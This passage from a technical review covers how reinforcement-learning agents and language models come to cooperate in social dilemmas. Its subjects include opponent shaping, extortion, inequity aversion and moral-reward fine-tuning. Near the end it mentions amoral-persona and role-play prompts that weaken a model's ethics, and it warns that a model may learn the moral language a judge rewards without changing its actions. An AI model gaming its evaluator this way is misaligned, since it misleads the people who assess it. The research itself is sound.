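2. In play, the finished agent starts with the cooperative policy. After each of its partner's actions, it estimates how much more the partner stands to gain than it would have from the action the cooperative policy recommends. To do this, it simulates the rest of the game many times from each of the two actions.
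3. The agent keeps a running total of these gains. When the total passes a set limit, it switches to the selfish policy for long enough to cost the partner more than it gained.
4. The agent then returns to the cooperative policy, whatever the partner did during the punishment.

The last step makes the strategy closer to the fixed-length punishments of the previous section than to tit-for-tat, which waits for the partner to cooperate first.

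Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that a partner does best to cooperate if lasting cooperation is always worth more to it than lasting mutual defection by more than d/δ, where d is the most it can gain from one deviation. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, this means (R − P)/(1 − δ) > (T − R)/δ, which simplifies to δ > (T − R)/(T − P). This is the grim-trigger threshold, which their result extends to games in which cooperating takes many steps. They also assume that the partner cannot do better than play selfishly while it is being punished.

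They tested the strategy in Coins, a game in which two agents move around a small grid collecting coins of two colours. An agent earns 1 point for any coin it collects, but if the coin is its partner's colour, the partner loses 2 points. The table gives average points per game.

| Strategy | Payoff when paired with itself | Payoff against a selfish agent, relative to a selfish agent's | Partner's gain from cooperating instead of defecting |
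|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative policy | 68 | −58 | −41 |
| Selfish policy | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| Constructed tit-for-tat | 63 | −16 | 33 |
| Grim trigger | 2 | 0 | −59 |

Only the constructed tit-for-tat made cooperation worthwhile for the partner. Grim trigger did no better than the selfish policy because it treated any departure from the expected action as a defection, even a harmless one, such as taking a different route to the same coin. Measuring the partner's gain avoids this mistake. The results were similar in a version of the video game Pong in which players lost more by conceding a point than they gained by scoring one.

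Lerer and Peysakhovich also trained a new selfish learner in Coins against a fixed copy of the strategy. The learner learned to cooperate, whereas one trained against the purely cooperative policy learned to exploit it. They could not repeat this in Pong because training there was unstable.

The agent needs a simulator of the game and the partner's reward function, but it doesn't need to know how its partner learns. Small biases in its estimates add up over time and can make it punish an innocent partner. A partner that always defects gains a little each time the agent returns to cooperation. The designer must also decide in advance what counts as cooperating, which is difficult when there are several ways to share the gains.

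The threat in this design gives only the partner an incentive. The agent that carries it out follows a fixed rule and would start by cooperating even if nobody could respond. Foerster and colleagues object that such methods hand-code reciprocity, which limits how widely the methods apply.

### Shaping the partner's next learning step

In LOLA, an alternative from Foerster and colleagues, each agent accounts for how its own policy affects what its partner learns. Such methods are called opponent shaping.

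Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of the two agents' policies, and V₁ and V₂ their expected returns. An independent learner changes θ₁ in the direction that raises V₁ fastest while holding θ₂ fixed. A LOLA agent instead tries to raise

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η ∂V₂/∂θ₂.

Here Δθ₂ is the step the partner would take if it were an independent learner, and η is the size of that step. For small steps, this leads the agent to change θ₁ in proportion to

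∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η (∂V₁/∂θ₂)(∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂).

The first term is the same as an independent learner's. The second multiplies how much the agent would benefit from a change in its partner by how much the agent's own policy affects the direction of that change.

The donation game with b = 3 and c = 1 shows what the second term does. Suppose the agent cooperates with probability p after the partner cooperates and q after it defects, while the partner cooperates with a fixed probability y. Over a long game, an increase in y changes the partner's average payoff at a rate of 3(p − q) − 1. Starting from p = q = y = 0.5, the two rules push the agent's policy as follows:

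| | Independent learner | LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| Push on p (cooperating after cooperation) | −0.5 | −0.5 + 9η |
| Push on q (cooperating after defection) | −0.5 | −0.5 − 9η |

The independent learner lowers both probabilities. The LOLA agent lowers q and, if η is above about 0.06, raises p, so it moves towards tit-for-tat. It gives no weight to the partner's payoff and makes this change because its own payoff is higher when the partner has learned to cooperate.

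Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation paid −1 per round and mutual defection −2. After 50 training runs, pairs of independent learners averaged −1.98 and pairs of LOLA agents −1.06. Each policy was a table of five probabilities, one for the opening move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) describes the strategy LOLA agents learned as tit-for-tat. When the LOLA agents estimated the derivatives from sampled games, their average fell slightly, to −1.17.

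A self-interested designer would also choose LOLA over independent learning in this game. Against an independent learner, a LOLA agent earned −1.28 and an independent learner earned −1.99. Against a LOLA agent, they earned −1.04 and −1.54 respectively. An agent that tried to exploit LOLA by modelling it as a LOLA learner earned −1.17, less than the −1.04 from plain LOLA. However, Foerster and colleagues tested only exploiters that learn by following gradients, and left open whether a wider search would find a way to take advantage of LOLA.

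The method depends on knowing a lot about the partner. In its basic form, the agent reads the partner's parameters directly and assumes the partner follows a particular learning rule. In a version of Coins, LOLA agents with this access took coins of their own colour about 80 per cent of the time. When they had to infer the parameters from the partner's behaviour, the share fell to about 60 per cent, not far above the 50 per cent for agents that ignore colour. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (Zhou, Hong and Kao, 2024) adds that modern training makes the partner's next step still harder to predict, because it adapts the step size for each parameter and reuses randomly chosen past experience.

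LOLA is also inconsistent when two LOLA agents meet, because each wrongly models the other as an independent learner. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant", since each agent expects to shape the other without being shaped in return. The paper also notes that LOLA's extra term can push agents away from policies where independent learners would have settled.

### Shaping a whole course of learning

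LOLA accounts for one step of its partner's learning, while Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS), which Lu and colleagues introduced in 2022, accounts for many. The shaping agent learns to maximise its total return over a long series of games, and its partner updates its policy between games. The agent doesn't need a model of the partner's learning rule. But to train the agent, the designer must restart the partner's learning from scratch many times, which Zhou and colleagues consider unrealistic when the partner's interests partly conflict with the agent's.

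An agent with this power doesn't necessarily use it to cooperate. Zhou and colleagues tested M-FOS in a game with the same payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection as Foerster and colleagues' game. Against an independent learner, M-FOS earned −0.65, more than it would have under mutual cooperation, while the learner earned −1.88, little more than under mutual defection. But when two M-FOS agents played each other, each earned about −1.01.

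This pattern is an example of extortion, a kind of strategy that William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, an extorting agent might cooperate 40 per cent of the time after its partner cooperates and never after it defects. Over a long game, a partner that always cooperates averages 3 × 0.4 − 1 = 0.2, and one that always defects averages 0. A partner that learns to increase its own payoff therefore learns to cooperate fully, and the extorting agent then averages 2.6.

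When two such agents meet, each responds to the other's moves. Cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by 1 but raises its expected payoff in the next round by 1.2, so both have reason to cooperate more. According to Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Meulemans and colleagues gave the same explanation for the success of learning-aware policy gradients, a related method from 2025. Agents first learn to extort independent learners, which moves them away from constant defection, and their attempts to extort one another then lead them to cooperate. On this account, the training population has to contain both kinds of partner.

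Weis and colleagues sort methods into two groups by how agents anticipate their partner's learning. Methods in the first group, such as LOLA and Advantage Alignment (Duque and colleagues, 2024), work out how the partner's next update depends on the agent's own policy. Those in the second, such as M-FOS and learning-aware policy gradients, learn from long sequences of the partner's updates. Researchers have applied both approaches to language models. Weis and colleagues place *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piché and colleagues, 2025) in the first group and *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) in the second.

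### Learning to read the partner during play

Weis and colleagues argue that much of this machinery is unnecessary. A network that reads the whole history of a game can work out its partner's strategy and adapt to it without changing its parameters, an ability called in-context learning. Because the agent adapts within each game, its partner can shape its behavior. Its parameters also change between games, which lets it learn to shape others.

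To produce this ability, they trained each agent in a mix of games, half against another learner and half against simple opponents whose five cooperation probabilities were drawn at random, without being told which kind of partner it faced. Each game was a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, repeated for 100 rounds. They used a standard training method and a new one in which the agent predicts how the game will unfold and favours moves with better predicted returns. With both methods, learners came to cooperate with one another.

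Two changes to the training made cooperation collapse. When the researchers removed the random opponents, agents had no need to adapt during a game, and they learned mutual defection. Agents also defected when the researchers told them at the start who their partner was. An agent that already knows its partner's type has less reason to respond to the partner's behaviour, so the partner has less to gain by influencing it.

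The researchers then tested the steps of this explanation separately. They froze an agent that had learned to adapt to the random opponents and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen agent, with a reward of about 0.9 using the prediction-based method and about 1.25 using the standard method, compared with 1 for mutual cooperation. When two extorting agents trained against each other, those using the prediction-based method came to cooperate. Those using the standard method moved towards cooperation at first, but some pairs later fell back into mutual defection, depending on the random seed.

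This approach requires no access to the partner's parameters, rewards or learning rule, but it does require a suitable range of training partners, which Du and colleagues identify as a central difficulty in preparing agents for strangers. The games' fixed length is also a concern, because backward induction predicts that self-interested agents will defect if they know a game will last exactly 100 rounds. Weis and colleagues treat 100 rounds as equivalent to an endless game because networks as small as theirs behave as if it were one. A more capable agent might learn to exploit the ending, and its partners might then learn to defect earlier.

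Weis and colleagues suggest that the approach could extend to large language models, which already learn in context and are trained on varied material. But their experiments used only small recurrent networks, so the results don't show whether language models trained this way would learn to reciprocate.

### Rewarding agents for returning influence

Zhou and colleagues' Reciprocators receive an extra reward for treating their partners as their partners have treated them. The calculation starts with influence, which measures how much an agent's action changes the other's expected return compared with the agent's usual behaviour. The Reciprocator keeps a running balance:

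new balance = old balance + partner's influence on the Reciprocator − Reciprocator's influence on the partner.

In each round, its extra reward is

old balance × Reciprocator's influence on the partner.

The balance is positive if the partner has been helpful and negative if it has been harmful, so the Reciprocator earns more by helping a helpful partner and harming a harmful one.

If both agents usually cooperate half the time in the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, and only immediate effects are counted, cooperating has an influence of 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 on the other agent and defecting has an influence of −1.5. If the partner cooperates in the first round while the Reciprocator defects, the balance becomes 1.5 + 1.5 = 3. In the second round, the Reciprocator earns an extra 4.5 for cooperating and loses 4.5 for defecting. This difference of 9 is much larger than the payoff of 1 it gives up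 by cooperating.

This difference remains even if the second round is the last. Training a Reciprocator therefore gives it a preference for reciprocity, similar to the taste for returning kindness in the first section, although the paper's title calls the agents self-interested. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the objection that giving both agents this reward may turn the dilemma into a cooperative game. They reply that the reward favours influencing the partner, not cooperation for its own sake. That is true, since a Reciprocator also earns reward for retaliating, but its objective still differs from its payoff in the game. When its partner is an independent learner, the Reciprocator's preference gives the partner an ordinary incentive to cooperate.

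The next table gives average payoffs from Zhou and colleagues' tournament in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each entry is the payoff of the agent named in the row.

| Agent | Against a Reciprocator | Against an independent learner | Against LOLA | Against M-FOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocator | −1.06 | −1.03 | −1.05 | −1.06 |
| Independent learner | −1.06 | −1.98 | −1.52 | −1.88 |
| LOLA | −1.08 | −1.30 | −1.09 | −1.02 |
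| M-FOS | −0.98 | −0.65 | −1.02 | −1.01 |

Reciprocators came close to full cooperation with every partner, and M-FOS gained only a small advantage over them. In Coins, Reciprocators led independent learners to take more coins of the learners' own colour. M-FOS mostly reached the coins first, which kept its partner from learning much. Two Reciprocators earned about 8 points per 32 steps, compared with about 2 reported for LOLA agents that had to infer their partner's parameters. These scores are only roughly comparable, because Zhou and colleagues used a version of the game with two coins at a time, while Foerster and colleagues used one with a single coin.

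Reciprocators don't need to know how their partners learn, but they must observe the full state of the game and everyone's actions and rewards. They measure a partner's influence against its usual behaviour, so once the partner cooperates reliably, its measured influence falls to zero (3 − 3 = 0 in the example above). The extra reward then fades, and the Reciprocator starts to exploit its partner. Its defections build up a debt, the partner begins to defect as well, and the extra reward returns and restores cooperation. Zhou and colleagues observed this cycle repeatedly against an independent learner. The designer also has to set the weight of the extra reward by hand, and the researchers did not test the method in environments designed to require shaping over longer periods.

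### Cooperation with no threat behind it

Independent learners sometimes cooperate, and this can look like reciprocity even when neither agent is able to reciprocate. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, studied Q-learning agents that have no memory of past moves, unlike the agents in the previous section that learned win-stay lose-shift. They therefore cannot represent tit-for-tat or any other strategy that depends on the last round. Each agent keeps one estimate of the value of cooperating and one of the value of defecting. It chooses the move with the higher estimate, except in a fraction ε of rounds, when it picks a move at random.

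In their game, two players each have 2 dollars to keep or invest in a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor g, between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally. Apart from a constant added to the payoffs, this is a donation game with b = g and c = 2 − g. When g was high, the agents cooperated most of the time, with irregular spells of mutual defection.

While both agents cooperate, an occasional random defection brings a high payoff, so the estimated value of defecting slowly rises. Eventually one agent starts to defect regularly. Its partner now gets little from cooperating and soon defects too. Both then receive the low payoff from mutual defection, and their estimates for defecting fall quickly because they defect in almost every round. They rarely try cooperating, so their estimates for cooperating barely change and still largely reflect the time when the other agent cooperated. Before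 long, cooperating looks better to both agents, so they return to it and the cycle repeats.

Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. The agents explore independently, but their estimates rise and fall together, so neither learns what happens when it cooperates and the other defects. In the notation used here, their result is that coupling can persist if

ε < 1 − √(c/b).

With b = 3 and c = 1, agents can remain coupled if they move at random in up to about 42 per cent of rounds. Rates of 10 per cent or less are common in practice. Once coupled, agents cooperate at least half the time. The proof assumes that both agents start with the same estimates, but simulations without this assumption gave similar results.

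The discount factor does not appear in the formula. Banchio and Mantegazza also show that coupling can keep prices high between two sellers whose algorithms give no weight to future profits, so no threat of later punishment could influence them.

These results suggest ways to distinguish coupling from reciprocity. The most direct is to freeze both agents' policies, force one agent to defect for a round and watch the other's next move. A tit-for-tat agent will defect, while a coupled agent will act as before. Freezing matters because a coupled agent that is still learning may defect after its partner does only because its estimate of the value of cooperating has fallen, which looks like punishment. A second test is to retrain the agents with a discount factor of zero. Self-interested reciprocity should disappear because future cooperation no longer counts, but coupling can survive.

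In a third test, the agent updates its estimates for both moves after each round, using the payoff that the move it didn't play would have earned against the partner's actual move. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that, with this change, memoryless learners of the kind they study learn to defect in the prisoner's dilemma. If cooperation among such agents disappears after the change, it came from coupling. Anyone planning to deploy frozen agents should run these checks first, because a coupled agent frozen during a cooperative spell will keep cooperating even with a partner that always defects.

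## Choosing a cooperative preference and training agents to have it

A designer can change what an agent is rewarded for instead of training self-interested agents to reciprocate. If the reward gives enough weight to the partner's payoff, the gap between the two payoffs or the act of cooperating, the agent does best by cooperating, even in a single round. The game's payoffs determine how much weight is enough.

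### Three forms of preference and their thresholds

Let x be the agent's payoff in a round and y its partner's. Three common objectives are:

- altruism, x + αy, where α is the weight on the partner's payoff;
- inequity aversion, x − φ·max(y − x, 0) − β·max(x − y, 0), where φ is the agent's aversion to being behind and β its aversion to being ahead;
- a fixed bonus, x + k if the agent cooperates and x if it defects.

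The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed inequity aversion in 1999. They wrote α where this formula has φ.

Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of the one-shot game if neither agent gains by defecting on a cooperator. For an altruist this means R + αR ≥ T + αS, or

α ≥ (T − R)/(R − S).

The right-hand side is the agent's gain from defecting divided by its partner's loss. In the standard matrix it is (5 − 3)/(3 − 0) = 2/3.

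Inequity-averse agents lose nothing under mutual cooperation, because their payoffs are equal. Defecting puts an agent T − S ahead, so cooperating is at least as good if R ≥ T − β(T − S), or

β ≥ (T − R)/(T − S),

which is 0.4 in the standard matrix. With a fixed bonus, the condition is R + k ≥ T, so k must be at least T − R = 2.

The same comparison against a defector gives a second set of thresholds:

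| Preference | Cooperates with a cooperator | Cooperates with a defector | Both thresholds in the donation game, b = 3 and c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism | α ≥ 0.67 | α ≥ 0.25 | 0.33 and 0.33 |
| Inequity aversion | β ≥ 0.4 | Never | 0.25 and never |
| Fixed bonus | k ≥ 2 | k ≥ 1 | 1 and 1 |

In the standard matrix, an altruist with α = 0.5 cooperates with a defector, because cooperating is worth 0 + 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 to it and defecting is worth 1.5. It defects on a cooperator, because defecting is worth 5 and cooperating is worth 4.5. Two such agents are therefore playing the game of chicken, and in both pure equilibria one exploits the other. Moderate altruism can thus produce stable inequality where a designer might have expected partial cooperation.

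The weights α = 1 and β = 0.5 make mutual cooperation an equilibrium in any prisoner's dilemma where taking turns exploiting each other earns less than mutual cooperation (2R > T + S). This is because the gain T − R is smaller than the loss R − S in these games. No fixed bonus works for all of them, since T − R can be any size, and a designer who rescales the payoffs must rescale the bonus too.

### Why inequity aversion creates a stag hunt

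An inequity-averse agent never does better by cooperating with a defector. It would earn S and suffer a further loss from being behind, while defecting would earn it P with no inequality. Mutual defection therefore remains an equilibrium however large φ and β are. With both set to 0.5, the standard matrix becomes:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3 | −2.5 |
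| **Agent defects** | 2.5 | 1 |

This is a stag hunt. An agent should cooperate only if it thinks its partner is at least 87.5 per cent likely to do so. Raising β makes cooperation less risky, but raising φ makes it riskier, because an agent that cooperates alone then suffers more from being behind. Cooperation is risk-dominant only if

β − φ > (T + P − R − S)/(T − S).

The right-hand side equals the risk-dominance threshold for δ in the repeated game, which is 0.6 in the standard matrix. Fehr and Schmidt argued that most people mind being behind more than being ahead, in which case β − φ is negative and the condition fails. Agents modelled on such people could sustain cooperation once they had it, but they would need other help to reach it.

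### Prosocial agents in stag hunts

Altruism can provide that help. In *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) trained pairs of agents in which neither, one or both were prosocial, meaning they weighted their own and their partner's payoffs equally (α = 1). In the simplest version, each agent received 2 if both hunted together and 1 if it foraged, whatever its partner did. The researchers varied the payoff for hunting alone.

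If hunting alone has a payoff of −2, a selfish agent should hunt only if it thinks its partner is at least 75 per cent likely to hunt. A prosocial agent should hunt if it thinks that likelihood is at least 37.5 per cent, partly because it also counts the harm to a partner left hunting alone. It is therefore more likely to start hunting, and its partner then learns that hunting is worthwhile. Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that making either agent more prosocial widens the range of starting beliefs from which a pair learns to hunt. In their experiments, one prosocial agent helped almost as much as two. The prosocial agent's own payoff also rose, so even a designer who cares only about that payoff could have reason to build a prosocial agent.

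The effect was less dependable in larger groups. When five agents formed a star, with one in the centre connected to all the others, making the central agent prosocial greatly increased the chance that everyone hunted, but one prosocial agent had little influence when all five were connected to each other. In another game, five agents chose how much effort to contribute, and the lowest contribution determined everyone's benefit. They coordinated poorly even when all five were prosocial.

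The effect of a single prosocial agent also depended on the details of the simulated world. In one world, a young plant was worth 1 point to the agent that picked it, and a mature plant was worth 2 points to both agents. A single prosocial agent helped because random movement often led agents to mature plants and a partner easily learned to wait. In another, a stag chased the nearer agent and injured any agent that met it alone. Early in training, the chased agent usually met the stag without its partner, so even a prosocial agent learned to stay away.

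In a prisoner's dilemma, unlike in these games, a selfish partner has no reason to cooperate when a prosocial agent does, and Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that it may exploit the agent instead.

### Inequity aversion in Cleanup and Harvest

In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) extended Fehr and Schmidt's formula to simulated worlds with five agents. Each agent compares its rewards with those of the other four and averages the resulting penalties. Because rewards arrive at different times, the agents compare running totals of recent rewards, in which older rewards gradually count for less. Every agent can see all the totals.

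In both worlds an apple is worth 1 point. In Cleanup, apples stop growing when waste builds up in a separate body of water, so some agents must leave the apples to clean the water. In Harvest, apples regrow faster when other apples are nearby, and an area that agents have picked bare never recovers. Agents can also fine one another, which takes 1 point from the punisher and 50 from the target. Agents trained on their own rewards alone failed to cooperate in either world.

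| Aversion | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| To being ahead | Large improvement when all five agents have it | Small improvement when all five have it |
| To being behind | No improvement | Large improvement, even when only one agent has it |

Hughes and colleagues explain the pattern by the behavior each penalty encourages. In Cleanup, an agent that is ahead can narrow the gap by cleaning, which produces more apples for the others. Two agents did most of the cleaning in the successful groups. In Harvest, an agent that is behind fines those who pick too much, and they learn to pick less, but the fines cancelled much of the reward the group gained by preserving the apples. Fines did not help in Cleanup because they give agents little reason to clean.

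The benefit disappeared when the researchers delayed the penalty. An agent that picks the last apples in an area gains now and loses much later, and reinforcement learners struggle to connect the two. Inequity aversion penalises the agent at once. Part of its success therefore comes from making a long-term consequence easier to learn, which could help even an agent with no lasting concern for fairness.

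Hughes and colleagues also built small two-player games that come close to the counterfactual test. In one, an agent could press a button that sent all its remaining apples to a partner in another room, who had no way to respond. Agents averse to being ahead pressed it significantly more often than self-interested agents, which did not press it. In another game, agents averse to being behind destroyed a richer partner's apples although they gained nothing by it. A designer who chooses aversion to being behind to deter defectors may also get agents that harm a partner for being better off.

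### Populations with mixed preferences

A group may do better if its members differ. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, gave each agent a target for how reward should be divided, called its social value orientation. They express the division as an angle whose tangent is the others' average reward divided by the agent's own. At 0° the agent receives everything, at 45° it earns as much as the others do on average, and at 90° the others receive everything. The agent maximises

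x − w × |target angle − actual angle|,

where w sets the strength of the preference.

They trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at random for each game. In some populations all agents had the same target, and in others the targets varied around a mean. The table shows the group's total return and an equality score, which is 1 when all agents earn the same.

| Population | HarvestPatch return | HarvestPatch equality | Cleanup return | Cleanup equality |
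|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, mean 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, mean 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

HarvestPatch is a version of Harvest with apples in separate patches. The 45° agents' failure in Cleanup resembles the stag-hunt problem. In the standard matrix, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both produce an angle of exactly 45°, so mutual defection meets these agents' target as well as mutual cooperation does.

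Uniform altruists earned high total rewards but shared them very unequally. Even when every agent wants the others to have the apples, some agent has to eat them. Most agents specialised in serving the group, and a few in collecting the rewards. The total return does not show this inequality, so evaluations of altruistic agents should also measure how rewards are distributed.

McKee and colleagues conclude that diversity helps agents learn more general policies. Their comparison does not fully separate diversity from the average strength of the preference, because they trained no uniform population at 75°. At 45°, the only mean that both kinds of population shared, the mixed populations earned slightly more, but the difference was small compared with the variation between training runs. The mixed populations' advantage at 75° could come partly from a target that is altruistic but still leaves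 each agent some reason to collect apples.

### Evolving the preference

Researchers who choose the form of a preference by hand may miss a better one. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) instead evolved the preference in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*. Each agent had a policy network, which learned by reinforcement, and a small reward network, which turned the recent rewards of all five players into an extra reward. They repeatedly copied the more successful networks and made small random changes to them.

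Without reward networks, groups earned about 0 in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest, where 400 is what agents get by picking apples as fast as they can. When each agent had its own reward network and partners met at random, results were no better in Cleanup and only moderately better in Harvest, because selection favoured selfish rewards. Matching cooperative agents with each other produced high returns. So did giving all five players in a game the same reward network and selecting reward networks by the group's total return, while still selecting policies by individual return.

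The shared network performed as well as Hughes and colleagues' hand-designed inequity aversion, without anyone having to identify the cooperators. But the players in each game shared one reward function, so none of them met a partner with a more selfish reward. The high returns therefore don't show how agents with the evolved preference would fare among defectors.

### Exploitation by defectors

At δ = 0.9 in the standard matrix, an agent with α = 1 that meets a constant defector earns 0 in every round, while the defector earns a discounted total of 50. Against a grim-trigger agent, the same defector would earn 14. More training will not correct this, because the altruist is already acting according to its objective. The two agents together earn 5 per round, compared with 2 if both defected.

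In this game, no weight makes an altruist cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors, because the weight would have to be both at least 2/3 and below 1/4. A fixed bonus fails for the same reason, since it would have to be both at least 2 and below 1. Such preferences can be selective only in games where cooperating with a defector requires a higher weight or bonus than cooperating with a cooperator.

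In the matrix game, inequity aversion gives an agent no reason to cooperate with a defector. Hughes and colleagues nevertheless describe their agents that were averse to being ahead as "quite exploitable", and point out that cooperation required the whole group to share the aversion. That requirement alone does not prove exploitation, because cooperation in a stag hunt also fails when players expect some of the others to defect. Whether or not the agents were exploited, their preference did not protect cooperation from selfish members of the group.

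Another solution is to make the preference depend on the partner's behaviour. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) penalised a language model for defecting on a partner that had cooperated in the previous round. In the standard matrix, adding a penalty of more than 2 to the game payoffs makes it best to cooperate after the partner cooperates and to defect after the partner defects. The agent then prefers to play tit-for-tat, even in a known last round, but it also shares tit-for-tat's vulnerability to mistakes.

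Exploitation is a concern for language models too. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) cites earlier studies in which ethical constraints encouraged models to cooperate but could also leave them more open to exploitation by self-interested agents. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, researchers trained some models on the sum of both players' rewards, equivalent to α = 1, and used them as cooperative partners. Models trained with Advantage Alignment, an opponent-shaping method, cooperated with these partners and avoided exploitation by models trained on their own rewards. The Advantage Alignment models learned to be selective in this way through self-interested learning.

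### Sensitivity to the chosen weights

A weight that is slightly too low can have no effect or, as with α = 0.5, produce an unequal arrangement. A weight that is too high can lead agents to reduce the pair's total payoff. Suppose an action lowers an agent's payoff by 3 and raises its partner's by 2. An agent with α = 2 takes it, because 2 × 2 is more than 3, although the total falls by 1. Peysakhovich and Lerer therefore mostly limit an agent's weight on its partner's payoff to the weight it puts on its own. Up to that limit, an agent sacrifices its own payoff only when the total rises.

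The effect of weighting others' rewards also depends on group size. If an agent in a group of 100 maximises the sum of everyone's rewards, its own reward is a tiny part of the total. The rest depends mostly on what others do, which adds noise and slows learning. Averaging the others' rewards before adding them to the agent's own keeps its own reward from becoming a negligible part of the total.

In simulated worlds, researchers have found suitable weights mainly by trial. McKee and colleagues tested several values of w on uniform altruists and chose 0.2 for HarvestPatch and 0.1 for Cleanup. Wang and colleagues found that evolution produced different kinds of reward for the two worlds. In Cleanup, it was enough to reward agents when other agents were rewarded. The network that evolved for Harvest combined two terms with opposite signs, which the researchers interpret as a way to also discourage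 others from taking too many apples.

The thresholds for a matrix game also don't carry over directly. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with a weight of only 0.05 on aversion to being ahead, far below the 0.4 required in the standard matrix. The running totals explain much of the difference. With the decay that Wang and colleagues used for similar totals, a factor of 0.975 per step, the effects of one apple add up to 1/(1 − 0.975) = 40 steps' worth. An agent that stays ahead of everyone therefore loses about 0.05 × 40 = 2 points for each apple, before discounting, which is more than the apple is worth. Changing the decay would change the strength of the preference even if the designer kept the same weight.

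### Moral rewards for language models, and what carries over

Language models start with habits from earlier training, including knowledge of the prisoner's dilemma. Tennant and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma2-2b, a small model from Google, on a repeated prisoner's dilemma with T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. One reward was the penalty for defecting on a cooperator, set at 3, well above the gain of 1 from doing so. Another, which they call utilitarian, was the sum of the two players' payoffs. This is equivalent to an altruism weight of 1, well above the 1/3 that is enough to make cooperating worthwhile.

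The researchers then tested the models on four other matrix games, and some of the learned strategies carried over. But the utilitarian model also cooperated in a game where cooperating lowered the joint payoff. A model that had learned to maximise the total would have defected there, so this one had at least partly learned to choose the cooperative action itself. The models' behaviour also changed when the researchers swapped the tokens for the two actions, which suggests that some of what the models had learned was tied to those tokens.

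Altruistic agents in simulated worlds have a similar problem. McKee and colleagues note that when all agents share a reward, some learn to serve the group and keep doing so no matter how the group's membership changes. Such an agent may clean reliably without having learned when cleaning is useful, which would be a case of goal misgeneralization. A designer can distinguish concern for others from a habit of cooperating by including games in which the usual cooperative action harms the partner and checking that the agent stops choosing it.

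A later paper, *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), describes another way of teaching a preference, which is to fine-tune GPT-4o on examples of the choices that a given objective implies. One objective was for the model to act as *homo moralis*, an agent that puts weight κ on the payoff it would get if its partner acted as it does, and weight 1 − κ on its actual payoff. Two such agents can sustain mutual cooperation in one round if R ≥ (1 − κ)T + κP, or κ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). This threshold is 0.5 in the standard matrix, the same as the grim-trigger threshold for δ, because in both cases the value of defecting is a weighted average of T and P. All the training examples came from a single game, a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first, so this method also depends on the model generalising from a narrow set of cases.

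*MoralReason* (2025) argues that Tennant and colleagues' test games were too similar to the training game to show generalisation. It rewards a model's moral reasoning as well as its choices, and tests the model on written scenarios not used in training.

In *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, a preprint under review, Singh (2026) combined these ideas by training models on the prisoner's dilemma and testing them on written scenarios involving issues such as deception and whistleblowing. The largest model, Gemma-2-27B, already cooperated in more than 95 per cent of rounds before training, so a moral reward for its actions had almost nothing to correct. In one run, only 10 of 3,040 responses triggered the reward. An ordinary prisoner's dilemma is therefore of little use for teaching such a model to cooperate or measuring whether it has improved.

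Training still affected the model's choices elsewhere. On 205 scenarios, scored from 0 (most ethical) to 1 (least ethical), Singh's untrained model averaged 0.060. Among versions whose training also included hostile prompts, the one rewarded for moral actions scored 0.041 and the one rewarded for moral reasoning scored 0.045. A version that received random rewards scored 0.062. Moral training made the model more resistant to prompts telling it to adopt an amoral persona, but role-playing a named fictional character still made its behaviour considerably worse.

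At the same time, the model's accuracy on ETHICS, an established benchmark of moral judgement, fell from 78 per cent to 66.5 per cent after either kind of moral training, because it changed answers that had been right. The training therefore carried over to situations far from the prisoner's dilemma, but it did not improve moral judgement generally. Singh's scenario scores also depend on one research group's ratings, and the reasoning reward came from another language model whose judgements nobody had checked against people's. Singh warns that a model trained this way may learn to use the moral language the judge rewards without changing how it acts, so a designer should score the agent's actions separately from its explanations.

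## Finding out which mechanism sustains the cooperation you observe

An evaluator cannot tell why an agent cooperates from a high rate of cooperation or from the reward that trained it. The evaluator has to change the conditions so that preferences and repeated-game incentives would produce different behaviour. This can be done in four ways, by removing future rounds, changing the agent's partner every round, hiding the agent's action from its partner, or letting the agent give when it can get nothing back.

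The table shows what four kinds of agent would do in each test. In an ordinary repeated game with a cooperative partner and a high enough δ, all four would cooperate.

| Test | Self-interested agent | Altruist with a high enough α | Agent with a taste for reciprocity | Agent that copies its partner out of habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known last round | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates after good treatment | Cooperates after cooperation |
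| New partner every round, no records | Defects | Cooperates | Has no kindness to repay, so may defect | Cooperates if its habit is to open that way |
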